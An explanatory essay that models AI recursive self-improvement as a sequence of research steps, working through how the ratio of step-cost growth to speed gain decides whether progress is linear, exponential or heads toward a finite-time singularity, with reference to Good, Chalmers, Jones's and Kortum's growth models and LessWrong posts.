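# AI self-improvement as a sequence of search steps: how the cost of each step determines the growth rate

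## The idea of counting self-improvement in steps

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system does some or all of the research that leads to a better AI system, which then continues the research. The term covers everything from AI that helps human researchers with their code to AI that does the research alone. The main question is whether AI progress would then accelerate, stay steady or slow down. One way to approach it is to consider the improvements one at a time and ask how much research each one needs and how much faster research goes afterwards.

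### Good's argument and its missing numbers

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good did not try to describe the later machines, since their designers would be cleverer than he was. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000, as the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010).

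Good's argument implies that machines will keep improving, but not how fast. Suppose each machine can design a better one, but the first redesign takes a year, the next takes two years and the one after that takes four. Every premise of the argument holds and machines keep improving, but nobody living through it would call it an explosion. Predicting the speed also requires knowing how much work each improvement involves and how long that work takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) notes that many people have since questioned Good's claim that an explosion is "unquestionable", and calls the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

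### The step model

Suppose an AI system that does AI research spends twelve months finding a change to its own training method, and the version trained that way does research 1.5 times as fast. The next useful change is harder to find and would have taken the original system 14.4 months. The improved system finds it in 14.4 / 1.5 = 9.6 months.

That is the whole model, and the rest is vocabulary.

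| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Step | one discrete improvement to an AI system, which comes from an insight or a search | the new training method |
| Step cost | the research work a step needs, in time at the starting research speed | 12 months, then 14.4 |
| Cost curve | how step cost changes from one step to the next | rising by a fifth per step |
| Research speed | research work per unit of calendar time, with the starting system set to 1 | 1, then 1.5 |
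| Speed factor (g) | the factor by which one step multiplies research speed | 1.5 |
| Cost factor (q) | the factor by which each step costs more than the one before | 1.2 |
| Time per step | calendar time from the start of one step to the start of the next | 12 months, then 9.6 |
| Time constant (τ) | the calendar time the first step takes | 12 months |

If step cost is counted in units of the first step, so that the first step costs 1 and the second costs 1.2, one relation ties these together:

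time per step = τ × step cost / research speed

Where g and q stay the same from step to step, the nth step takes τ × (q/g)^(n−1), so steps get shorter if g is larger than q and longer if q is larger. In the example, the steps take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, and so on. If the speed factor stays at 1.5 but each step takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, the steps take 12, 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months. Good's argument applies equally well to both cases, and in both, twelve steps multiply research speed by about 130. The first system completes them in under five years, while the second needs almost forty.

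The two factors also combine into a single number, the returns to research (r), which is how many times research speed doubles when cumulative research work doubles. If running research in parallel loses no efficiency, r = ln g / ln q. The dividing line is r = 1, and r is about 2.2 for the first system and 0.7 for the second.

*Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, contains an early version of this idea ("foom" is slang there for a very sudden takeoff). The post describes each improvement with two numbers, the factor by which it multiplies the system's performance and its difficulty. At any given level of intelligence, an improvement that is twice as difficult takes twice as long. The post sorts the improvements by how much they raise performance relative to their difficulty, highest first, and groups them into tiers that each double the quality of the software. Doublings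 come at a steady pace if each tier is twice as difficult as the one before, speed up if difficulty rises by less than that, and slow down if it rises by more.

The time constant sets the speed of growth without changing the shape of the curve. If the first step took twelve days instead of twelve months, every later date would come proportionally sooner. That difference matters a great deal to anyone living through it. In the post's example, an AI first matches the world's whole AI research community in 2080, after eighty years of work that began in 2000. At first, that AI adds one community-year of progress per year to a stock of eighty, so growth is a little over 1% a year and the doubling time is more than half a century. These figures depend on the assumption that every calendar year contributed equally, but the reasoning is sound and shows that exponential growth can be very slow.

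Real improvements will differ in g and q, which the relation treats as constant. Part of a step may also take the same time however fast research goes, such as a wait for a factory to deliver chips, and any such delay adds to the time the relation gives. The total time per step, including the delay, is also called generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations and chain reactions.

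### Kinds of growth

"Explosive" is a loose word, and the differences it hides matter here. The definitions below use readings at equal intervals, say once a year.

- Linear growth adds the same amount each time: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.
- Polynomial growth follows a power of elapsed time. With squares it runs 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The additions get larger, but the percentage rate falls, here from 300% to 56%.
- Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each time: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The percentage rate is constant and so is the doubling time.
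- Super-exponential growth has a percentage rate that keeps rising, so that successive doublings take less and less time. Rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% turn 100 into 110, 132, 172 and 240.

A model has a finite-time singularity if the quantity it describes passes every finite level before a fixed date. The standard example comes from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and Chalmers retells Yudkowsky's version. In it, computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once AI systems do the research, the first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In the step model, g is 2 because each step doubles the worker's speed, and q is 1 because each step takes as much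 work as the last. The example with q = 1.2 also has a singularity, because its steps take 12 + 9.6 + 7.7 + … months, which add up to exactly five years.

It is easy to assume that super-exponential growth always ends this way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis from the research group Forethought, traces the assumption to a habit of modelling. Many models set the rate of increase of a capability A equal to a constant times a power of A:

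dA/dt = k × A^p

If a quantity grows at a speed proportional to its p-th power, growth is linear for p = 0, quadratic for p = ½ and exponential for p = 1. For every p above 1, the quantity becomes infinite in finite time, so no equation in this family gives faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite. Other growth patterns can. For example, if the growth rate rises from 10% a month to 20% to 30% and keeps climbing like that, growth is always super-exponential, but the quantity is finite on every date.

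Modellers need not believe that a singularity will literally happen, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that probably nobody in the field does. Physicists treat a singularity in their equations as a sign that the model must fail somewhere before that point, because something it omits has taken over, and the same reading works here. In the five-year example, a complete round of research, from the start of the search to a working new system, would have to take less than a second by the 79th step. Some obstacle will have intervened well before that. The model may still be accurate for the period people would have to live through, in which research speed rises a thousandfold or a millionfold.

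(Chalmers himself uses "singularity" more broadly, for any intelligence explosion of Good's kind, whether or not anything in it goes to infinity.)

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Good never states the assumption he needs to get from one better machine to a long series of them. Chalmers supplied it in the 2010 article as the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is also at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. If this keeps holding, each generation can be 10% more intelligent than the last, and 49 generations multiply intelligence by a hundred. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as the conclusion requires.

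Chalmers lists several ways the thesis could fail, and calls diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle". By structural he means that the obstacle lies in the nature of intelligence and design, rather than in something like a war or a decision to stop. In his example, a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains never total much more than 21%, however many generations follow.

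Chalmers thinks this outcome unlikely, because small differences in design ability seem to make large differences in what gets designed. As an example, he thinks Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it is a single comparison, and Turing could build on his predecessors' mathematics. Chalmers does not claim to have settled the matter. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the article, he regrets that none of them concentrated on the thesis and adds that the success of his argument may depend largely on it.

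In the step model, the thesis is that g, the gain in research speed per step, does not shrink toward zero. It leaves open q, the rise in cost per step, so it does not determine how long the steps take. If every step raises research speed by 10% and costs by 5%, the steps get shorter. If costs rise by 50% per step instead, each step takes 36% longer than the one before, and the machines keep improving but ever more slowly. Chalmers bases the "soon" in his conclusion on a separate premise, that machines beyond the human level will run on much faster hardware than brains do. But hardware of a fixed speed, however fast, only shortens τ, and the steps still get longer if q exceeds g.

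### Why research speed is the measure

A further difficulty for the proportionality thesis is that "10% more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. The philosopher David Thorstad is among the thesis's critics, and the Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance on problems such as chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. How severe these diminishing returns are depends on the scale used to measure performance. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo ratings in chess are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, whose ratios give the odds that one player beats another. The same games can therefore show a linear rise in Elo and an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.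 Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

Research speed avoids most of this trouble. A system with a research speed of 2 finishes in one month what the starting system would finish in two, and rescaling can't change that because the unit is calendar time. Research speed is also the quantity used in the relation for time per step. To predict dates from a measure of general intelligence, we would first have to convert it into research speed, and nobody knows how. Chalmers shows that the argument for an explosion works for any capacity, not just general intelligence, as long as systems with more of it are proportionately better at making systems with more of it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate.

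Cleverness still counts on this measure, to the extent that it saves time. A system that thinks no faster than its predecessor but tries fewer bad ideas has a higher research speed. The measure works poorly for a discovery that the starting system could never have made, however long it worked. Such a step can't be expressed as a finite number of months at the starting speed, so the model can include it only if the unit is based on a later system's speed.

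A rise in research speed need not bring an equal rise in other abilities. Several recent economic models track only the computational efficiency of AI systems that are already as good at research as people are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that these are strictly models of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. A hundredfold rise in research speed could come from a much more intelligent system or from the same system running a hundred times faster. The step calculation is the same in both cases, although the resulting systems would be very different.

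## Doubling cost against linear cost, worked through

If progress is measured by research speed, the cost curve and the gain per step are enough to calculate when each step finishes. In this example, a system starts with research speed 1 and needs one year for its first step, so τ is one year. Each gain takes effect only when its step is finished, so the system's speed stays constant during a step. The costs are hypothetical, chosen for easy arithmetic, and ignore any minimum time a step might need.

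### Steps that double research speed

Suppose every step doubles research speed (g = 2) and requires the same amount of work. This is Solomonoff's example, except that the first doubling takes one year instead of two, so the total time never passes two years, however many steps follow.

If the cost rises linearly, the steps cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The speeds are still 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the first four steps take 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 years. The tenth step costs ten times as much as the first, but the system works at a speed of 512 by then and finishes it in about a week. The total time is again finite. It equals (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) + (½ + ¼ + …) + (¼ + …) + …, which is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

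If each step doubles research speed but the next step takes twice as much work, every step takes one year. Research speed then grows exponentially, reaching 1,024 times its starting level after ten years.

If the cost triples with each step, the step times are 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.38 years. Four steps are complete after 8.1 years and the fifth not until year 13.2, so the speed after ten years is only 16. In the long run, each step multiplies the elapsed time by about 1.5 and doubles the speed. Speed therefore grows polynomially, as time to the power p, where 1.5^p = 2 and p is about 1.7.

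### Steps that add the starting speed again

A step might instead add a fixed amount to research speed. If that amount equals the starting speed, research speed goes 1, 2, 3, 4.

With constant cost, the steps take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on. They keep getting shorter, as they did when each step doubled the speed, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit. The total reaches two years with the 4th step, three with the 11th, four with the 31st and five with the 83rd. Each further year contains about 2.7 times as many steps as the year before, so growth is exponential. After ten years the system has completed 12,366 steps and works at 12,367 times its starting speed.

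With linear cost, the nth step takes n units of work, and the system does it at a speed of n units per year. Every step therefore takes a year, and speed grows linearly, from 1 at the start to 11 after ten years.

With doubling cost, the first six steps take 1, 1, 1.33, 2, 3.2 and 5.33 years. After ten years the speed is 6. Reaching 11 takes 119 years, and reaching 21 takes more than 55,000. In the long run, each extra unit of speed roughly doubles the time elapsed, so speed grows roughly logarithmically with time.

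| Gain per step | Step cost | Time per step (years) | Growth | Speed after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles speed | constant | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | finite-time singularity at year 2 | none: past every finite level |
| Doubles speed | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5 | finite-time singularity at year 4 | none: past every finite level |
| Doubles speed | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | exponential | 1,024 |
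| Doubles speed | 1, 3, 9, 27 | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 | polynomial, degree about 1.7 | 16 |
| Adds 1 | constant | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | exponential | 12,367 |
| Adds 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | linear | 11 |
| Adds 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1.33, 2 | roughly logarithmic | 6 |

If "the difficulty doubles each time", the speed after ten years could be 1,024 or 6, depending on how much each step increases it. Knowing how long each step takes isn't enough to determine the growth rate either. With one step every year, growth is exponential if each step doubles the speed and linear if each step adds a fixed amount.

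A common informal argument against an intelligence explosion doesn't establish how fast the cost of each step rises. The LessWrong post *The first AI probably won't be very smart* argues that self-improvement doesn't work like compound interest, because new ideas get harder to find as the AI uses up the easy ones, and nothing guarantees that its intelligence will keep pace with the difficulty. That is the right comparison, but "harder and harder" only means that costs rise, and they also rise in the case where infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The post's conclusion requires costs to rise faster than research speed, which its author says only seems likely.

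In the table, a system that adds only one unit of speed per step at constant cost is, after ten years, twelve times as fast as one that doubles its speed per step at doubling cost. Both need one year of starting-speed work for each unit of speed gained, but the doubling system has to finish a large step before it can use any of the gain, while the other uses each unit as soon as it is added. The same effect occurs with interest of 100% a year, which doubles the money in a year if paid annually but multiplies it by e, about 2.72, if paid continuously.

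### The q/g rule

When g and q are both constant, each step takes q/g times as long as the one before, and the first N steps together take

τ × (1 − (q/g)^N) / (1 − q/g)

If q is smaller than g, (q/g)^N shrinks toward zero, and the total time never exceeds τ/(1 − q/g). When τ is one year and each step doubles research speed, the limit is two years if cost stays constant and four years if cost rises by half at each step. If q equals g, every step takes τ. If q is larger than g, the total time has no limit, and in the long run research speed grows as a power of time with degree ln g / ln(q/g).

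The ratio also determines how long the explosive case takes. If each step raises speed by only 10% and cost by 5%, growth is still explosive, but the ratio is about 0.95 and the limit is 22 years for the same one-year first step.

A cost curve like 1, 2, 3, 4 has no constant q. Its cost factors are 2, 1.5, 1.33 and so on, falling toward 1, so the rule has to be applied one step at a time. The first two steps take equal time because 2/2 = 1, and later steps get shorter. If the costs are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the steps take 1, 2, 2.25, 2, 1.56 and 1.13 years. They get longer before they get shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into twelve years. Someone who timed only the first three steps, which take more than five years, would report a clear slowdown.

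Whether infinitely many steps fit into a finite time depends on the whole cost curve, and strong returns on one stretch can make up for weak returns on another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats returns measured over a finite period as limited evidence about what follows. The finite time can also be very long. If costs rise as the tenth power of the step number, infinitely many doublings take about 409 million years.

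The cost factor q can also change from step to step. Suppose each step doubles research speed, so g = 2, and the nth step costs 2^(n−1)/n, which gives costs of 1, 1, 1.33, 2, 3.2 and so on. Then q is below 2 at every step but rises toward 2, and the steps take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on. These times have no finite sum, so there is no singularity. After ten years the system has doubled its speed 12,366 times, an increase by a factor with 3,723 digits, which is still finite. A singularity therefore requires q to stay below g by some margin, or at least to approach it slowly enough.

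*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the requirement that the step times have a finite sum the Zeno condition. Step times of 1/n^1.01 meet it, but step times of 1/n do not. The essay recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec found the same boundary in a model where each generation of computers helps to design the next. If each generation takes the same amount of design work, a linear rise in speed is too slow for a singularity, but a quadratic rise is enough. For example, speeds of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on give step times of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of a year, and the whole infinite series adds up to less than 20 months.

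### Tiers that double software quality

In practice, improvements vary in size, so *Why AI may not foom* groups them into tiers, with each tier amounting to one doubling of software quality.

Suppose each improvement on the list multiplies speed by 1.41, so that two of them double it, and the improvements would take 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4 years at the starting speed. Each successive pair is a tier, so the three tiers would take 1, 2 and 4 years at that speed. The first tier takes only 0.4 + 0.6/1.41 = 0.82 years, because the first improvement speeds up work on the second. Each later tier also takes 0.82 years, because it has twice the work of the tier before and the system starts it at twice the speed. This meets the post's condition for a steady doubling time.

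Bundling steps makes different lists of improvements comparable. If ten steps are merged into one, the gain becomes g^10 and the cost factor q^10, but which of the two is larger stays the same, and so does the ratio of their logarithms. The additive cases can therefore be compared by bundling their steps into doublings of speed. With constant cost, going from speed 1 to 2 takes one step, from 2 to 4 takes two and from 4 to 8 takes four, so the doublings cost 1, 2 and 4. The cost factor is q = 2 per doubling, which gives exponential growth. With linear cost, the doublings cost 1, 5, 22 and 92, and the cost factor settles near 4. With doubling cost, they cost 1, 6, 120 and 32,640, and there is no constant q.

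By the same conversion, the threshold for gains of 10% is a cost increase of 10% per improvement. Doubling research speed takes eight such improvements. If each were twice as hard as the last and the first took one year, all eight would take about 145 years.

Making improvements in descending order of (1 − 1/u)/d finishes any given list soonest. Here u is the performance factor, d is the difficulty, and 1 − 1/u is the share of all later research time that an improvement saves. The post ranks by u/d instead, which wrongly puts a useless change with u = 1 and d = 0.1 (a ratio of 10) ahead of a doubling with d = 1 (a ratio of 2). Under the corrected ranking, the useless change scores zero and goes last.

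More fundamentally, the ranking assumes that d is known. One commenter on the post objects that nobody can know how hard a problem is before solving it. The commenter's example is from mathematics, where the proof that five colours are enough for any map takes half a page, while the proof for four colours takes hundreds. A real AI would make improvements in an order that depends partly on luck, and it would find some easy ones late. Its tiers would therefore be more uneven than the ideal ones, with higher early costs. The post itself treats the contents of each tier as an unknown fact about logic, like whether an efficient algorithm exists for some task.

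Another commenter argues that the tiers must run out. For a given task on given hardware, some program is the most efficient possible, so software that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. After that, the next step in the step model has infinite cost, whatever q was before. The argument is sound for a fixed task, but it doesn't establish how many tiers there are below the limit.

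The post's own evidence suggests few doublings. It reports that between about 1970 and 2001, improvements in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, made typical programs only 3.3 times as fast if they worked mostly with whole numbers and 8.1 times as fast if they worked with decimals. That is fewer than two doublings for the first group and about three for the second. But compilers don't change the programmer's choice of algorithm. A commenter points out that choosing better algorithms for the same scientific problem gave speedups of about a thousand times, or ten doublings, and that an early self-improving AI would presumably be running on many new and poorly optimised algorithms.

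A single improvement that more than doubles speed covers several tiers. Bundling improvements into tiers can still classify a list that contains one, but it gets the dates wrong. An eightfold gain that costs 7 takes seven years, while three doublings costing 1, 2 and 4 reach the same speed in three years. The tiers also don't determine τ, and the post takes its 58-year doubling time from a separate estimate.

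### The same threshold in Jones's equation

Economists usually describe research with a continuous equation. The most common starting point for models of AI progress is a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their individual productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures the loss from working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers get only 1.41 times as much done, because they duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

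Growth theorists call the model semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but the growth rate stays constant only if the number of researchers keeps rising. With L fixed and β positive, technology grows only as a power of time. A fixed L corresponds, in the step model, to a research team whose speed stays at 1 whatever it discovers. If the cost doubles with each step, the team's steps take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years. Jones argued that technology had grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown exponentially.

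If AI systems do the research, better technology means more researchers. Recent models let A stand for the computational efficiency of AI and set the amount of AI labour equal to the available computing power times A. With computing power held constant, L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β)

The step model translates into this form directly. Under this equation, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so the time that A takes to grow by a factor g changes by g^(β−λ) from one step to the next. Without parallel losses, λ is 1 and the factor is g^(β−1). In the step model it is q/g. The two agree if q = g^β, which gives

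β = ln q / ln g

With doubling steps, constant cost means β = 0, doubling cost means β = 1 and tripling cost means β = 1.58. The returns to research are r = λ/β. If λ is 1, r equals ln g / ln q from the step model. Growth is faster than exponential if 1 + λ − β exceeds 1, which means λ > β, or r > 1 when β is positive.

Parallel losses raise the threshold that capacity growth must pass for steps to get shorter. Let g be 2 and q be 1.5. If all the extra research capacity is useful, r is 1.71 and infinitely many steps fit into four years. If λ is 0.5, doubling the capacity yields only 1.41 times as much research, which is less than the 1.5-fold rise in cost. Each step then takes 6% longer than the last, and r is 0.85. The size of this loss depends on how capacity grows. Twice as many copies of an AI may duplicate one another's work, but a single copy running twice as fast avoids that duplication.

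*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the condition in a second form, using elasticities to separate the links in the loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in an input. In Jones's original model, the only loop runs from technology back to the discovery of new technology, and its elasticity is 1 − β. With researchers held constant, that exceeds 1 only if existing ideas make new ones easier to find, which would mean a q below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

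AI research adds a second loop, through the capability of the AI systems. Its strength is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, multiplied by the elasticity of discovery with respect to capability. Progress accelerates without outside help if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. Suppose β is 0.6 and λ, taken as the elasticity of discovery with respect to capability, is 0.8. If capability rises in proportion to efficiency, the total is (1 − 0.6) + 0.8 = 1.2 and growth accelerates. If a 1% gain in efficiency brings only 0.7% more capability, the total is 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.96 and growth slows, even though ideas are no harder to find than in the first case.

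A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* calls the use of schematic differential equations "horrifically bad" and says that a simple check of the units shows them to be meaningless. But the units are consistent if A is research speed relative to the starting system, which is a pure number, and k is measured per year. For doubling steps at doubling cost, k is ln 2 divided by τ, or 0.69 per year. The commenter also says that nothing known in advance makes self-improvement slow enough for people to react to. The equation can't settle this, because it takes τ as an input.

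### Three meanings of the letter r

Published values of r are comparable only if they use the same definition. r can mean the returns to research, λ/β, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* it means the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1, but when λ is 1 they are equal only at that threshold. The table assumes that each step doubles research speed, the first step takes one year and there are no parallel losses.

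| Cost factor q | β | r as λ/β | r as 1 + λ − β | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 2 | singularity at year 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 1.71 | 1.42 | singularity at year 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | exponential |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.42 | polynomial, degree 1.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | linear |
| 8 | 3 | 0.33 | −1 | square root of time |

An r of 0.5 means linear growth under the first definition and quadratic growth under the second. *Why AI may not foom* uses r differently, for the ease of finding further improvements. Multiplying this r by the amount of hardware gives the growth rate of software quality, much like the interest rate on a bank balance. This r has no threshold, and in the step model it belongs with τ.

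### Close to the threshold

Small differences in q matter most when q is close to g. If each step doubles research speed, cost factors of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 give r values of 1.08, 1 and 0.93.

| Steps completed | Research speed | Years if q = 1.9 | Years if q = 2.0 | Years if q = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8.0 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 12.8 | 20 | 33.1 |
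| 40 | about 1 trillion | 17.4 | 40 | 121 |

The three systems finish their first five steps within a year of one another. The speed of the system with q = 1.9 grows without limit as year 20 approaches. By that year, the system with q = 2.0 has reached a speed of a million and the one with q = 2.1 has reached 16,384. In the long run, the speed of the q = 2.1 system grows as roughly the 14th power of time, which would look like exponential growth for many years without very good data.

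Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge, as do Cunningham and colleagues, because it requires the total elasticity to be exactly 1. Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion in a passage quoted in *Why AI may not foom*, where he expected improvement that feeds back into itself either to peter out quickly or to take off. With constant factors and unlimited steps, the knife-edge does separate two very different outcomes, but growth on the slow side need not peter out quickly. With q = 2.1, research speed is still doubling every few years after a millionfold gain, and even with q = 3 it grows without limit. If the improvements run out after twenty steps, all three systems reach the same final speed, in times ranging from 13 to 33 years.

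The first few step times reveal little about which side of the threshold a system is on. By the fifth step, they have drifted to 0.81 years for q = 1.9 and 1.22 years for q = 2.1, about a fifth either side of a year. If the cost of individual steps also varies by a fifth because some ideas are harder than others, five steps are too few to tell the two cases apart.

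## Where the cost curve comes from: searching a space of designs

In the worked examples, the cost curve was given. One way to derive it is to treat research as a search. A system proposes a design, tests it and keeps it if it beats the best one so far. If every try takes the same amount of research work, the cost of a step is proportional to the number of tries it needs. How that number rises depends on how rare better designs are.

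### Independent draws

In the simplest search, each try is an independent random draw from a fixed collection of designs. If one design in 100 beats the current best, finding a better one takes 100 tries on average. In general, the expected number of tries is one over the chance that a draw beats the current best. The actual number depends heavily on luck. In the one-in-100 case, there is a 37% chance of finding nothing better in the first 100 tries and a 5% chance of finding nothing better in the first 300.

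As the best design improves, fewer designs beat it, so the cost of each search step rises. How fast it rises depends on the upper tail of the distribution of design quality, which describes how common very good designs are. In the cases below, a design's quality is the research speed of a system built from it.

Suppose first that the tail is a power law, so that the chance of a design exceeding quality x is x^(−α). Each doubling of quality then multiplies the search cost by 2^α. Here g = 2 and q = 2^α, so the returns to research are r = ln 2 / ln 2^α = 1/α.

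With α = 1, one design in 1,024 reaches a speed of 1,024. The cost doubles with each doubling of speed, so growth is exponential. With α = 0.5, one design in 32 reaches that speed. The cost rises by a factor of only 1.41 per doubling and r is 2. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first. With α = 2, about one design in a million reaches a speed of 1,024. The cost quadruples with each doubling, r is 0.5 and research speed grows linearly.

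These are averages, and a search often overshoots. Under a power law, a new record beats the old one by a factor of y or more with probability y^(−α). So one record in ten is at least 100 times as good as the last one if α is 0.5, 10 times as good if α is 1, and about 3 times as good if α is 2.

If design quality has an exponential tail, each equal gain in quality multiplies the number of tries needed by the same factor. If that factor is ten per unit of speed, reaching speeds of 2, 4 and 8 takes 100, 10,000 and 100 million tries. Each doubling takes roughly the square of the number of tries the previous one took, so q keeps rising and r falls toward zero. Research speed grows roughly logarithmically, as it did when each step added a fixed amount and the cost doubled from one step to the next.

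Quality may also have an upper bound. Suppose designs are spread evenly between speeds of 0 and 10. At a speed of 9, one draw in ten is an improvement. At 9.5 it is one in 20, and at 9.75 one in 40, so halving the remaining gap doubles the number of draws needed to find an improvement. The gains in speed also shrink, so the system approaches 10 without reaching it. If designs are rarer near the bound, the number of draws needed rises even faster.

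| Tail of design quality | How the cost rises | r | Growth of research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 1.41 times per doubling | 2 | finite-time singularity |
| Power law, α = 1 | 2 times per doubling | 1 | exponential |
| Power law, α = 2 | 4 times per doubling | 0.5 | linear |
| Exponential | constant factor per equal gain | falls toward 0 | roughly logarithmic |
| Uniform up to a maximum | 2 times per halving of the gap | falls toward 0 | levels off at the maximum |

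As with Elo ratings, the choice of scale matters, because the same designs can have a thin tail on one scale and a fat tail on another. Suppose designs earn points on a test, and finding a design that scores one point higher takes 10% more tries. The scores then have an exponential tail. If each point also raises research speed by 10%, research speed has a power-law tail with α = 1.

### Kortum's model of research as search

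When tries are independent draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next try beats all K previous ones is about 1/K. The best of 2K tries is equally likely to come from the first half or the second, so a system that has made K tries needs K more for an even chance of a new record. The distribution's tail affects how large the improvements are, but not how often they come.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses this property to explain why American inventors were granted about 40,000 patents in 1915, in 1950 and again in 1985, even though US research employment had grown enormously and productivity had kept rising. In Kortum's model, researchers sample possible production techniques from probability distributions, and the best techniques found so far form the technological frontier.

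The working paper that preceded it, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), gives the derivation for the case where new techniques are drawn from a distribution that never changes. A new technique earns a patent only if it beats every earlier technique for the same product. The first technique always does, the second does with probability 1/2, and the hundredth does with probability 1/100. The expected number of patents after n techniques is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like the logarithm of n. If research effort grows exponentially, patents arrive at a constant rate, whatever the distribution.

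Steady productivity growth requires a more specific distribution. For a constant flow of patents to produce steady exponential growth, the average patent must improve on the previous best by the same percentage, however good that best already is. Kortum shows that only a power law, or Pareto distribution, meets this condition. Productivity then grows at λ times the growth rate of cumulative research, where λ = 1/α.

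This λ is r in the step model and is unrelated to the λ in Jones's equation. Kortum notes that statistical estimates of λ are generally below 0.1, which means doubling productivity would take more than a thousand times as much search. These estimates come from industrial research and imply that such research accounts for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth. They are weak evidence about AI systems that search for better AI systems.

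The researchers in Kortum's model also don't get faster as technology improves, and growth depends on their number rising, as in Jones's 1995 model. Exponential growth is then possible for any α, although a larger α makes it slower. If the search improves the searchers themselves, α = 1 becomes the dividing line between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down.

The fixed distribution is a strong assumption too, since one discovery often makes others easier. The working paper leaves out such spillovers for simplicity. The published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, lets past research improve the distribution, but only within limits, because very strong spillovers would contradict the observed fall in patents per researcher. In the step model, a spillover lowers q.

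### Combining ideas: Weitzman and Jones

New designs often combine old ones, so each successful design adds more combinations to search. The economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model on this idea in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by generating new ideas than by processing an abundance of potential ideas into usable form.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a numerical example. A stock of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs yield a useful idea, testing them all adds 49 ideas, which can then form new pairs. Five rounds later there are 1.6 million untested pairs, and one round after that, 153 million. If testing a pair costs a million dollars, the entire output of the United States in 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests a year. From then on, the testing budget determines how fast the stock of ideas grows.

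*Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) restates Weitzman's model with a success probability that depends on how much research each candidate receives. As candidates become plentiful, the expected cost of a useful idea approaches a constant. If each useful idea also adds a fixed amount to research capacity, growth is exponential, as in the step model's case of fixed additions at constant cost. This requires that the share of useful combinations not fall. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* reports that growth in Weitzman's model can stop if combining ideas gets harder over time, and can become infinite if it gets easier.

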